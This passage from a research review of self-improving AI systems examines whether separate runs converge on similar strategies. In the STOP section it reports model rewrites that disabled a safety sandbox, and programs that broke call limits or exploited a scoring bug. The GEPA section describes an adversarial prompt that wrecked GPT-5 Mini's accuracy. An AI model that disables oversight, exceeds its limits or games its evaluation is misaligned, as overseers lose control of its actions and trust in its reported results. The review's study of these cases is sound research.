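With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell across 25 runs, and only three runs (12%) gained at least 3%. A standard confidence interval for the true rate of such gains is about 4% to 30%. If the true rate is 12%, a set of five runs would contain no gains of that size about 53% of the time, so five runs could easily have suggested that GPT-3.5 never improves its scaffold. Performance with Mixtral, an open model, declined more gradually, partly because many of its changes were harmless, such as rewording a prompt or adding documentation.

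GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable strategies, including genetic algorithms, which GPT-4 also proposed. But GPT-3.5's implementations tended to be wrong or too simple. The two models' strategies overlapped, at least by name, while their scores moved in opposite directions.

Within a run, later changes mostly extended the first idea, even though the starting prompt asked for novel improvements. In one ten-round run, the first change made the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, depend on how many calls the improver had used. The next change added early stopping and varied the number of requests per call. The improver did not begin to alternate between high-temperature exploration and low-temperature refinement until the seventh round. Robeyns and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their coding agent. We cannot tell in either case whether the first idea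 was an accident or the one the model would usually propose first, because nobody compared the first ideas of separate runs.

### Recall or discovery

GPT-4 proposed these strategies for searching over programs, among others:

- Beam search, the most common, keeps the best few candidates and develops each of them further.
- Genetic algorithms make random changes to candidates and combine parts of different ones.
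- Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but does so less often as the search goes on.
- Bandit methods divide a limited number of trials between options that have done well and options that the search has rarely tried.
- Decomposition improves a program one function at a time.

Zelikman and colleagues compiled this list from many proposals. The system did not select all of them, and some came from an earlier version of the starting improver. The list does not include counts for each run, so it shows what GPT-4 can propose but not whether separate runs converged on the same strategies.

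Most of these methods are in textbooks on optimisation. Zelikman and colleagues credit GPT-4 with applying genetic algorithms and simulated annealing to a new problem, not with inventing them. In support, they point out that this version of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Tree of Thoughts, a well-known method that explores branching lines of reasoning much as beam search does, appeared two years later. GPT-4 could not have copied that paper, but it could still have taken beam search from its training data and applied it to the programs it was given.

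The flawed proposals are more informative because they look like recall of a template. Many of the genetic algorithms changed random characters in a program or joined the first part of one program to the last part of another. These are textbook operations on strings, and they nearly always break working code. Only a small subset used the language model to make the changes and combinations, which gives the method a chance of working. Those versions required some adaptation, although a model that writes many versions may occasionally adapt one correctly by chance.

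If the model is only recalling strategies, they should appear about as often before any scores have come back as after. To measure how often models would disable a safety sandbox, Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each write 10,000 independent rewrites of a starting improver. A search for two pieces of code flagged 0.42% of GPT-4's rewrites and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. The same rewrites could be sorted by strategy and compared with the final improvers from many full runs. If a strategy such as beam search were equally common in both, selection by score would have added little, but if it were rare in the single rewrites and common in the final improvers, selection would explain much of the difference.

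Researchers could also use a model with public training data and check whether a strategy appears there, or choose a task on which the textbook methods do badly. Repeating the original experiment with a current model would be less useful for this purpose, because the model may have learned about STOP during training.

Some of STOP's behaviour was clearly due more to the scorer. When the experimenters did not strictly enforce limits on the number of model calls, most early programs still stayed within them, but those that exceeded them scored better, so the improver selected those. In another case, a program returned predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, and the scoring code calculated an accuracy of over 1,000%.

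### Promptbreeder

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) also rewrites its own variation step, but it works on prompts. It maintains a population of 50 units. A unit typically contains two task prompts, which are instructions for answering a question, and one mutation prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting a task prompt. To create the starting population, the system combines a problem description with a random mutation prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt", and a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step". The model's continuation of this text becomes a task prompt.

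In each generation, the system pairs the units at random and scores them on batches of 100 training questions. It then overwrites the loser of each pair with a changed copy of the winner. A run typically lasts 20 to 30 generations. The system picks at random from nine mutation operators, which fall into five classes:

- Direct mutation rewrites a task prompt according to the mutation prompt, or ignores existing prompts and asks for a fresh hint about the problem.
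- Estimation-of-distribution mutation shows the model a list of current prompts or past winners and asks it to continue the list.
- Hypermutation rewrites the mutation prompt and then applies the new version.
- Lamarckian mutation shows the model correct worked answers and asks what instruction produced them.
- Crossover and context shuffling borrow a task prompt from another unit or replace some of the worked examples that accompany a prompt.

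These choices have opposite effects. Copying winners over losers lets a lineage that gets ahead early take over the population, much as one colour can come to dominate a Pólya urn. Asking for a fresh hint counteracts this, because the hint does not depend on what the run has already found. In early tests by Fernando and colleagues, the model copied entries when given a list of prompts and scores, so they hid the scores and removed near-duplicates. For another operator, they listed the prompts from worst to best but told the model they ran from best to worst, which seemed to make its proposals more varied.

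The best prompt that Promptbreeder found for GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, was little more than the word "SOLUTION". It scored 83.9% with Google's PaLM 2-L model. OPRO, another prompt optimizer, had reached 80.2% on the same model with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which shares no wording or obvious strategy with Promptbreeder's prompt. Wording still mattered, since a carefully designed prompt called PS+ scored only 60.5% on the same model. There may be several very different prompts that work well, even if many reasonable ones don't.

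This comparison is between two systems, so it cannot show how much repeated runs of Promptbreeder would differ. The main text does not give the number of independent runs. It describes a typical run in which scores kept rising throughout, so final prompts might differ only because the searches were unfinished.

### GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), improves systems that contain one or more prompts, and makes fuller use of the information in each failure. In each round, it runs a candidate version of the system on a few training examples and collects the candidate's reasoning, its outputs and any written feedback from the evaluator, such as a compiler error. A language model uses this record to identify what went wrong and rewrite one of the prompts. If the new version does better on the same examples, GEPA adds it to the pool of candidates and tests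 it on a larger set of examples.

GEPA finds the best candidates for each example in the larger set and discards any that another candidate matches or beats on every example. It then picks one of the rest to build on, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which each is best. Suppose prompt A has the highest average score and is best on three examples, while prompt B is best on a fourth. GEPA builds on A 75% of the time and on B 25% of the time, whereas a greedy rule based on average score would always choose A.

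Agrawal and colleagues compared selection rules on four tasks, keeping the model, Qwen3 8B, and the rest of the system fixed. The average gain over the starting prompts was 12.4 points with GEPA's rule, 6.1 with the greedy rule and 5.1 with beam search. In one example, a greedy search found one new strategy, then used the rest of its budget trying to refine it without success. These results are good evidence that the selection rule affects whether a search stalls. However, the main text does not give the number of independent searches behind each score, so luck may account for part of the gap.

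The GEPA paper also tested whether prompts evolved with one model work with another. On GPT-4.1 Mini, prompts that GEPA evolved with Qwen3 8B averaged 62.0 over six benchmarks, compared with 65.2 for prompts evolved with GPT-4.1 Mini itself and 53.0 for the starting prompts. On HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, the prompts evolved with Qwen3 8B scored higher than those evolved with GPT-4.1 Mini, 54.7 to 51.7.

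One explanation is that both models identified the same features of the tasks. For example, in a benchmark that requires several searches for documents, a useful prompt tells the model to look for what the first search missed. If prompts from both models contained the same lessons, that would suggest the scoring task contributed to convergence, though the shared starting prompts could also have contributed. Similar scores alone cannot establish this, but Agrawal and colleagues published both models' final prompts, so anyone could compare them.

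Small differences in wording can also have large effects. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective, the optimizer found a prompt that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 76% to 10%. The prompt kept the original task and answer format and added irrelevant facts, including that honey never spoils. Most of the model's responses then ended with the placeholder copied from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

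### Meta Agent Search

Meta Agent Search, introduced in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), designs whole agents. A model called the meta agent writes the function that defines how an agent handles a task. The system gives it an archive of earlier designs with their scores, and it proposes a new design and checks twice that the idea is novel. The system then tests the new agent, gives the meta agent up to five chances to fix errors, and adds the result to the archive.

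For the main case study, Hu and colleagues ran 25 iterations on ARC, a set of puzzles in which an agent must infer a rule for transforming coloured grids. GPT-4 designed the agents, which used GPT-3.5. The third iteration produced a design that generates several answers, refines them and combines the best. Many later designs reused this pattern. The final agent's elaborate feedback mechanism drew on ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12.

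The starting archive may explain this apparent path dependence. It already included one agent that combined several answers, one that refined its own answer and one that combined deliberately diverse answers. The third iteration's design is close to a mixture of these, so other runs from the same archive might well find it too. Hu and colleagues also ran the search from an empty archive, and comparing the designs from the two conditions would help show how much the starting agents contributed. The five repetitions in the ARC study can't be used for this because they evaluated finished agents and didn't repeat the search.

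El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) later tested whether the archive helps. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, they compared three ways of choosing which earlier designs the meta agent sees, and ran each version three times on four benchmarks.

| What the meta agent sees | Average test score of the best agent |
|---|---:|
| All earlier designs, as in Meta Agent Search | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting agents | 55.9 |
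| The seven best designs so far | 55.2 |

The best of the starting agents averaged 49.0. Showing the meta agent every earlier design worked worse than having it start fresh each time. An early idea therefore did not necessarily help the later designs that reuse it. The difference between the last two versions is too small to interpret with three runs.

El and colleagues also measured convergence in behaviour by checking whether agents answered the same questions correctly. The agents often behaved alike. Agents that the meta agent designed from the best earlier ones tended to be the most similar, but agents it designed without seeing any previous attempt were only slightly less similar, so much of the similarity cannot come from a shared lineage within the run. It could come from the meta agent, the seven starting agents or the benchmark. The agents also relied on language models to answer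 the questions, and the same questions may have been easy for all of them. The main measure of similarity also rates high-scoring agents as more alike, although a second measure showed similar trends. El and colleagues did not compare agents from different runs, so the result does not show how similar separate runs are.

### How different models revise the same agent

In *Agents of Change*, Belle, Barnes and colleagues (2025) ran the same system with three models on the board game *Settlers of Catan*, in which players collect resources, build settlements and race to ten points. In one version of the system, the same model played the games and revised the player's prompt over ten rounds, using game results and web searches. Each model then used its best prompt to play ten games against a conventional game-playing program.

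| Model | Points without revision | Points with the best revised prompt | Average change in prompt length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 4.4 | 53.4% |
| Mistral Large | 3.6 | 3.7 | 13.9% |

Claude wrote detailed plans for where to settle, which resources to favour and how to respond to opponents. GPT-4o made narrower changes to its mid-game play and trading. Mistral mostly reacted to problems in the latest games. Claude and GPT-4o changed the length of their prompts by similar proportions, so the amount of revision does not explain the difference in their results.

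Belle and colleagues describe one sequence of revisions for each model, so readers cannot tell a model's usual style from what happened in that one run. The scores also combine the ability to write a plan with the ability to follow it, and Claude may have been better at both. Giving Claude's best prompt to GPT-4o would help separate these abilities, much as Agrawal and colleagues moved prompts between models.

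In another version, the models rewrote the agent's code. Claude again made the largest changes, but the published scores are inconsistent. Claude's agent has 2.8 points in the main results and 6.1 in the appendix, and the scores for the other two models also differ. The descriptions of how the models revised code are therefore more useful than the scores.

### What the best run leaves out

Most of these papers present the most successful prompt or agent, with little about the other endings that the same system could have reached.

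| Experiment | Independent searches | What the authors report about variation |
|---|---|---|
| STOP with GPT-4 | 5 | Average score and standard error |
| STOP with GPT-3.5 | 25 | Average score and the share of runs that improved |
| Promptbreeder | No number in the main text | A typical run |
| GEPA | No number in the main text | Scores under different selection rules |
| Meta Agent Search on ARC | One search described | Repeated evaluations of its agents |
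| El and colleagues | 3 per setting | Scores, and similarity among all the agents |
| Catan | One sequence described per model and method | Average results over several games |

None of these experiments reports how many strategies separate runs had in common. Publishing only the best result can also make a system look more convergent than it is. Suppose 30% of runs develop a certain strategy and always outscore the others. A laboratory that makes five runs and publishes the best will publish that strategy about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83). If three laboratories do this independently, all three will publish it about 58% of the time. If each instead published one run chosen at random, all three would publish it less than 3% of the time.

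## Published runs of coding agents that rewrite themselves

Coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds leave clearer records than most prompt optimizers. Every change is an edit to a program, so when researchers publish the edits, readers can see which features a run added and in what order. But each of the best-documented designs comes from a single expensive run.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

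SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent of Robeyns and colleagues, tests its newest agent on four benchmarks and stores the results in an archive. The agent with the highest utility so far then studies the archive, chooses one improvement and writes it into the code of the next version. In one published round, a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent can call) compared earlier versions and looked at the problems they had handled best and worst. A reasoning model helped turn these observations into a proposal. Another sub-agent wrote the feature and its tests, and a third checked the result.

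The starting agent already had sub-agents for coding, problem-solving and reasoning, a tool for analysing the archive, and an overseer. The overseer was a separate model call that checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck. The agent's whole-file editor was much cruder than these components.

Robeyns and colleagues list fourteen successive changes from their fifteen-iteration run. The first was a "Smart Editor" that picks an editing method for each edit. Nine later changes also deal with editing files or handling diffs, such as a component that cleans up the editor's input and another that shortens the diffs it prints. The remaining four help the agent find or summarise code. The agent added one of these, a tool that finds where a function or variable is defined, in the ninth iteration and revised it in the twelfth and fourteenth.

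This list fits their remark that later ideas tend to be variations on the first ones. They suspect this also makes runs differ more from one another, but give no data from repeated runs. Their one example of a poor start, a fixation on caching open files, is not in the list, so it presumably comes from an unpublished run.

The scoring task could also explain the list. One of the four benchmarks tests file editing and another tests finding where a symbol is defined, so half directly reward the run's two themes. In a separate run, Robeyns and colleagues scored the system on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The features they highlight from that run include a geometry specialist, a symbolic calculator and an independent verifier for mathematics, and none concerns file editing. Scores barely improved, partly because the main agent often passed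 the question to a reasoning model that already did well. Still, the change of theme suggests that the first idea was largely a response to how the system was scored.

Chance could still have affected the choice of parent. SICA's utility formula, applied to the published averages without timeout penalties, gives 0.600 for the third revision and 0.598 for the first. The next three iterations would then have built on the third revision because of another lead small enough to be noise. This may have had little effect on the design, since the third revision extended the first one's Smart Editor, but a near-tie between two very different agents would matter more.

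### How the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents

SICA always builds on its best agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) of Zhang and colleagues keeps every agent that can still edit code and gives almost all of them a chance to become the next parent. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive. Among agents with no children, one that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.50, one that solves 40% has 0.27, and one that solves 20% has 0.05. If the 50% agent had nine working children, its weight would also be 0.05.

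However, the penalty for having children applies to each agent separately, not to all the agents that share a design. Suppose an agent that solves 40% of tasks has four working children, which inherit its editing tool and score the same. The parent's weight falls from 0.27 to 0.05, but each child has a weight of 0.27, so the family's total rises to 1.13. A design that gets ahead early can therefore fill much of the archive, as one colour can in a Pólya urn, even though the rule favours agents with few children.

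Two models contribute to each change. OpenAI's o1 follows a fixed prompt and reads the parent agent's code, the log of a task it failed, its attempted solution and the tests the solution had to pass. It then proposes one general improvement, written as a feature request. The parent agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, implements the request in its own code.

The system first tests each new agent on ten tasks and discards it if it can no longer edit code. Agents that pass go on to 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to another 140. Testing in stages saves money, since 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, but it leaves most of the archive with imprecise scores. If an agent's true success rate is 30%, its score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points.

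After 80 iterations, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run. The gain on the full Polyglot benchmark was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Luck probably explains some of this difference, because the agent that scores highest among dozens on 50 tasks is likely to have scored above its true ability.

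### What the ablations removed

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-improvement: the starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No open-ended exploration: each working agent replaces the last | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy: the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

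The version without open-ended exploration did worst, and its final score on Polyglot matched its starting score. Because it has no archive, a harmful change stays in place unless a damaged agent later repairs it. On SWE-bench, only 32.5% of this version's agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system.

When the starting agent wrote every change, the run made early gains that soon tapered off. The greedy version chose parents as SICA does, but without penalties for time and cost. It reached a similar score, about 10 points below the full system on SWE-bench. These results suggest that ancestors with mediocre scores contributed a good deal to the final agent, but they are less reliable the more the score would vary if the same version ran again.

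### One run on SWE-bench, three on Polyglot

The full system ran three times on Polyglot, with a mean score of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On a 50-task test, only scores of 38%, 42% and 42% give these figures. The published run scored 38.0%, so it seems to have been the lowest of the three, and Zhang and colleagues did not simply publish their highest-scoring run.

Based on the three scores, and assuming scores are roughly normally distributed, a fourth run of the full system would have a 95% chance of scoring between about 29% and 52%. The greedy version scored 30.0%, just inside this range, and the version without self-improvement scored 28.0%, just below it. The version without open-ended exploration scored 14.0%, far below the range. On Polyglot, the case for keeping an archive is therefore fairly strong, but the case for sometimes building on weaker agents is less certain.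 Each ablation has only one published score, so how much its score varies between runs is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs for SWE-bench, where one run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, they compare the three runs only by score, so the agents that scored 38%, 42% and 42% might have similar features or quite different ones.

### The winning lineage on SWE-bench

Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, and a later agent in the lineage then outperformed all its predecessors. A greedy system would not have built on either of the lower-scoring agents. It is unclear whether they really were weaker, because two equally good agents tested on 60 tasks can easily differ by several points by chance.

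A large share of the later agents descend from node 24, the agent described earlier that edits by exact text replacement. The final agent almost certainly does too, because the published changes behind it include the same replacement command. Node 6, the other agent in that comparison, came earlier in the run and scored 17 points lower. If the two had the same number of children, node 24 would have been about four times as likely as node 6 to become a parent.

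The two designs diverged before either agent wrote any code, because o1 wrote both feature requests and asked for exact text replacement in one and edits to lines or tokens in the other. (Judging from the code that followed, the two requests appear to be under each other's node headings in the appendix.) The difference between the two tools therefore comes at least partly from o1's requests.

The idea of finer editing came up at least twice in one run, so it would probably come up in other runs with the same models and starting code. The timing of a good version may depend more on chance. The archive reduced the role of chance in this run by letting other branches try again after node 6's weaker version.

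### The same features on two benchmarks

The final agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot share five features. Both can view part of a file by line number and replace an exact passage of text. Both make several attempts at a task, use test results to choose among them, and make the results of earlier attempts available to later ones.

Only the SWE-bench agent rejects solutions that change nothing but test files, summarises its conversation when it gets too long, and uses a model to break ties between solutions. The Polyglot agent added commands for inserting text and undoing an edit, and separate ways of reading test output for Python, JavaScript and Rust. By this count, the agents share five of eleven features, a Jaccard overlap of 0.45, though broader categories would raise the figure.

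The runs used different programming tasks for scoring. The same two models wrote the changes in each run, and both starting agents had only a shell and a whole-file editor. The overlap could therefore come from the models or the starting code, which contains several hints. The starting editor's description includes the sentence "No partial/line-range edits or partial viewing are supported." Both runs removed this sentence when they added those abilities. The formatting advice in o1's Polyglot prompt also uses a setting called "edit_line_ranges" as an example.

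The SWE-bench agent also started with a hint about selection, because its main file imported a function called "score_tie_breaker" before any of the published changes. When the run later added several attempts per task, it used this function to choose between them. The Polyglot run also arrived at repeated attempts, but its published edits do not use the function, so the function cannot be the only reason for the strategy.

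The agents shared strategies but did not perform equally well. On Polyglot, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9%, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot. But the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, less than half of the SWE-bench agent's 50.0%. The Polyglot agent evaluates its attempts with a fixed set of test commands for each language, which may suit short exercises better than large repositories.

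How much a feature helps also depends on the model that uses it. The Polyglot run used o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to solve the tasks. When Zhang and colleagues substituted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold scored 33.3% and the starting scaffold 32.0%. Most of the benefit disappeared, so some features the run kept may have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

### When a high score is a poor guide

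SICA and the DGM both rely on the assumption that agents with higher scores tend to produce better descendants. Wenyi Wang and colleagues questioned this in their 2025 paper on the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They distinguish an agent's benchmark performance from its "metaproductivity", its potential to lead to better agents, and report that the two often do not match.

Clade metaproductivity is named after the clade, the biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. To estimate it for an agent, the system pools the results of the agent's whole clade and calculates the fraction of tasks solved. Suppose agent A solves 40 of 100 tasks and its three children solve 30, 32 and 34. Agent B solves only 30, but its children solve 42, 45 and 47. A's clade solves 136 of 400 tasks, or 34%, and B's solves 164, or 41%. The new system would favour B, whereas the DGM's formula would make A more than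 twice as likely as B to become the next parent.

Wang and colleagues found that this estimate correlated more closely with how well an agent's descendants eventually did than the measures that guide SICA and the DGM. This fits the bacterial contest described earlier, in which the eventual winner started with lower fitness. It also suggests how an early accident could have a lasting effect. If a selection rule favours agents that happen to score well but whose descendants improve little, a run can use up much of its budget on them before it explores a more productive lineage.

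Pooling does not remove chance. Early in a run, most agents have few or no descendants, and a promising agent whose first child is broken will look worse than it is. Clade-based selection could raise scores without making separate runs agree more closely.

### Hyperagents and the editable improvement procedure

The DGM uses a fixed prompt to turn failures into feature requests. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step editable as well. A hyperagent is a single program with a task agent that solves the tasks and a meta agent that can modify the whole program, including itself. The meta agent starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. In the main experiments, the rules for choosing parents and evaluating agents stay fixed.

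Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each method five times and reported medians with 95% bootstrap intervals, which they calculated by resampling their results. If they resampled whole runs, each interval should extend from the worst run to the best, because the best of the five runs is the median in about 6% of resamples, and so is the worst. The intervals therefore give a rare indication of how much separate runs differed.

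In one set of runs, the system spent 100 iterations improving at two tasks together: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. If the intervals are read as the range across runs, all five runs scored between 0.59 and 0.75 on paper review. Without an archive, the median was 0 and the interval reached 0.56, so at least three of those runs scored 0, while the best did almost as well as the weakest run of the full system.

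The starting agent scored 0 on paper review because its answers were not in the required format. Until a run fixes this, no other improvement can raise the score. A run that happens to find the fix early has many more iterations left for selection to improve the agent, so a small accident can lead to a large difference in the final score. The runs that ended at 0 may have been slow rather than stuck, since they might have found the fix with a larger budget.

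The robotics results include some evidence of convergence in behaviour. The final test was to write a reward function that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible. Reward functions from the full system almost always led the robot to jump, which works better than standing tall. Those from a version of the DGM that the researchers had customised for these tasks often led it to stand instead. This suggests that most of the five hyperagent runs found the better solution, though the comparison includes no run-by-run count of successes.

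### Did memory and performance tracking arise more than once?

Some hyperagents wrote themselves a persistent memory to store conclusions and plans for later iterations. According to one entry, generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but rejected too many papers, and a later version should combine the strengths of generations 55 and 64. Some also added a performance tracker that records each generation's scores and compares recent averages with older ones.

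Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute these features to the agents they selected for a later transfer experiment, one from each of the five runs. This suggests that the features arose in more than one run, but the main account gives examples without a count for each run. It also doesn't show that the features arose separately in different domains, because the same runs worked on both paper review and robotics, and the published memory entry covers both. When the agents later moved to grading mathematics, they started from their existing code.

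The starting setup may also have encouraged both features. It told the meta agent where to find earlier evaluation results and how many iterations remained. Organising those results and keeping notes on them is a natural next step. The experiment logs are public, so researchers could check in how many runs the agent did this, and when.

The transfer experiment tested whether these histories had lasting effects. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues chose agents whose descendants had improved most in relatively few steps, a criterion that resembled clade metaproductivity. They then kept each meta agent fixed while it spent 50 iterations developing programs to grade solutions to Olympiad problems. The transferred agents reached a median of 0.630, while the original starting agent reached 0. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620 and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit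 came from the improvement procedure.

The transferred agents' advantage had mostly disappeared after 200 iterations in a longer experiment in which the meta agents could keep changing. Their runs had a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs from the original agent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The starting code strongly affected how quickly the system improved but had little detectable effect on its final score. Someone who saw only the 50-iteration results could have mistaken this difference in speed for path dependence.

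The longer experiment gave the runs more time and also let the meta agent keep changing, so it does not show which of these closed the gap. It also compares scores, and the two groups may still have ended with different designs. If runs from the original agent also developed memory and performance tracking by iteration 200, that would be much better evidence of convergence in strategy.

### Changes that pass between lineages

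In the DGM, each agent has one parent. If one branch develops a better editor and another learns to summarise long conversations, no agent can inherit both features. An agent can have both only if one branch discovers the other's feature for itself. The combination of features a run ends with can therefore depend on which discoveries occur in the same lineage.

Two later systems relax this restriction. Group-Evolving Agents (Weng et al., 2026) evolves a group of agents as a unit and lets its members share experience. The Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) also passes changes between lineages.

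Sharing should make the outcome depend less on where a useful feature first appears. If separate runs eventually discover the same good features, sharing should also make their final agents more alike. But it could spread a mediocre early design to every lineage before a better one appears. Some evolutionary code searches reduce this risk by dividing their candidates into partly isolated groups called islands. Finding out which effect is stronger would require comparing the final features of several runs with sharing and several without, because higher scores would not show it.

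### Features that recur across systems

Finer-grained editing, repeated attempts and some form of memory appear in more than one of these systems, but the systems also started with much in common.

| System | Models that write the changes | Starting code | Finer editing | Repeated attempts with selection | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for reasoning | Several tools and sub-agents; whole-file editor | Added | Not in the list of changes | Not in the list of changes |
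| DGM on SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with requests from o1 | Shell and whole-file editor; tie-breaking function available | Added | Added | Summaries of long conversations; record of earlier attempts at a task |
| DGM on Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with requests from o1 | Shell and whole-file editor | Added | Added | Record of earlier attempts at a task |
| Hyperagents (paper review and robotics) | Commercial models with frozen weights | Shell and an editor with text replacement, insertion and undo | Present from the start | Not among the highlighted features | Notes and scores kept across generations |

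The entries under "Memory" are quite different strategies, and grouping them makes the systems look more alike than they are. A DGM agent's record of attempts helps it with a single task, while a hyperagent's notes help its descendants decide how to change the program.

Finer editing is the strongest candidate for a recurring discovery, because all three runs that began without it added it. But all three used the same model and started with a whole-file editor, so we can't tell whether a different model would make the same change, or whether a run would add finer editing if its starting editor had some other weakness.

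The command names are another reason for caution. In October 2024, Anthropic released an editing tool alongside the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that these systems used. Its commands include "str_replace", "insert" and "undo_edit", and the Polyglot agent added commands with these names. The description of the DGM's starting editor also shares several sentences with that of the fuller editor in *Hyperagents*, which has the same commands. The DGM's starting editor therefore looks like a cut-down version of a familiar tool, and the runs may have been restoring the missing parts. Claude's familiarity with the tool may not fully explain the names, because on SWE-bench "str_replace" came from o1's feature request.

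Unlike the DGM, SICA did not add repeated attempts, although both used the same version of Claude. SICA's scoring rule penalized them heavily. The starting agent took an average of 130 seconds and $1.91 per problem, so three full attempts in a row would take 390 seconds and cost $5.73. That would exceed the five-minute limit, and exceeding the limit halves the utility. Even if the attempts solved every problem, the agent's utility would be about 0.30, compared with 0.59 for a single attempt at its original accuracy. The DGM ranked agents by the tasks they solved, with no deduction for time or cost within its limits.

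This contrast suggests that the scoring task influenced which strategies survived, though the starting code may also have contributed. A direct test would be to rerun SICA several times with the same model and starting agent, but without its time limit or its penalties for time and cost. If repeated attempts appeared in most of these runs, the scoring rule would probably be why they were absent from the published run.

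There are also fewer independent tests than papers. *Hyperagents* shares two authors with the DGM and reuses much of its search procedure. The starting editor in *Hyperagents* already includes the commands that the DGM had to add, so none of the later system's runs could rediscover them.

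## Experiments in which a model rewrites programs with nothing to select on

Coding agents may add finer editing tools because their benchmarks reward better editing, not because the model tends to write such tools anyway. Removing the scorer is one way to study the model's own tendencies. Gurkan and colleagues had language models change a small program hundreds of times in a row and accepted every valid result, good or bad. Selection therefore cannot explain any pattern in the changes, and the remaining explanations are the model, its instructions and the starting program.

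At each step, the model receives a description of the programming language, the current program and a one-line instruction, such as "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." Its answer becomes the next program. A checker rejects only answers that break the rules of the language, and the model then generates another answer using the error message. The model never receives a score or any earlier program in the chain.

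### Programs and their skeletons

The programs steer an agent around a grid. Four tests check whether the cell ahead, to the left or to the right contains a wall, a hazard, a resource or nothing. AND, OR and NOT combine or reverse these tests. The agent can move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. IF chooses between two statements, WHILE repeats one, and PROGN runs two in order. A short program looks like this:

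```
PROGN(WHILE(NOT(IS_WALL(LEFT)), TURN_LEFT),
      IF(IS_HAZARD(FORWARD), TURN_RIGHT, MOVE_FORWARD))
```

The agent keeps turning left until there is a wall on its left. It then turns right if there is a hazard ahead and otherwise moves forward. To get the program's skeleton, Gurkan and colleagues replace every action with ACTION, every direction with DIR, every test with PRED and every AND, OR or NOT with BOOL:

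```
PROGN(WHILE(BOOL(PRED(DIR)), ACTION),
      IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION))
```

There are 192 ways to fill in the IF part and 48 to fill in the WHILE part, so roughly 9,000 programs share this skeleton. A chain could therefore produce a new program at each of 300 steps without changing the skeleton.

### How far the chains narrowed

For the first experiment, ChatGPT wrote 50 versions of the instruction line. Gurkan and colleagues combined each version with a small, a medium and a large starting program to run 150 chains of 300 steps. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, cheap Google model, wrote the changes. For comparison, the researchers ran another 150 chains with subtree mutation, a standard random operator that picks a point in the program and replaces everything below it with random code.

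On average, the random chains visited about 270 different programs and 143 different skeletons. Of the model's chains, 71% visited fewer than 100 programs and 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons. Gurkan and colleagues report a median of about 10 skeletons for the model's chains, but the median calculated from the counts in their appendix is 7.

The comparison with subtree mutation probably overstates the model's role in this. Subtree mutation can replace half a program in one step, while many of the instructions to the model asked for "slight", "minor" or "small" changes. A model that follows them by swapping LEFT for RIGHT keeps the same skeleton, and so would a random procedure that swapped one such detail at a time.

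The repetition of exact programs is harder to explain by small changes alone. The short program above allows 19 different single-detail changes. If each change were random, the next one would undo it about 5% of the time, and a chain would visit well over 250 different programs in 300 steps. The medium starting program has more details to vary, yet the median chain from it visited fewer than 40 different programs. So the model was making the same few small changes over and over.

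Gurkan and colleagues found that the size of the starting program had only a modest effect. This is true of structure, where the median chain visited 7 skeletons from the small program, 5 from the medium one and 9 from the large one. The effect on exact programs was bigger, with medians of 37, 39.5 and 150. A longer program has more details to swap, so a chain can produce new text for longer while its structure barely changes.

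### The effect of the instruction

The number of skeletons a chain visited depended heavily on the wording of the one instruction line. Four of the 50 versions asked for "creative" or "exploratory" changes in some form, and one asked for "structural changes". Every chain under these five instructions visited at least 20 skeletons, compared with only 5 of the other 135 chains.

Similar prompts can give very different results. When the small program was the starting point, a request for "structural changes" led to 124 programs, while a request for "a change to the existing structure" led to 28. Gurkan and colleagues conclude that the effect of a prompt is hard to predict. But each figure comes from a single chain, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

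The second experiment helps with this, because it repeated four of the instructions 30 times each from the medium program:

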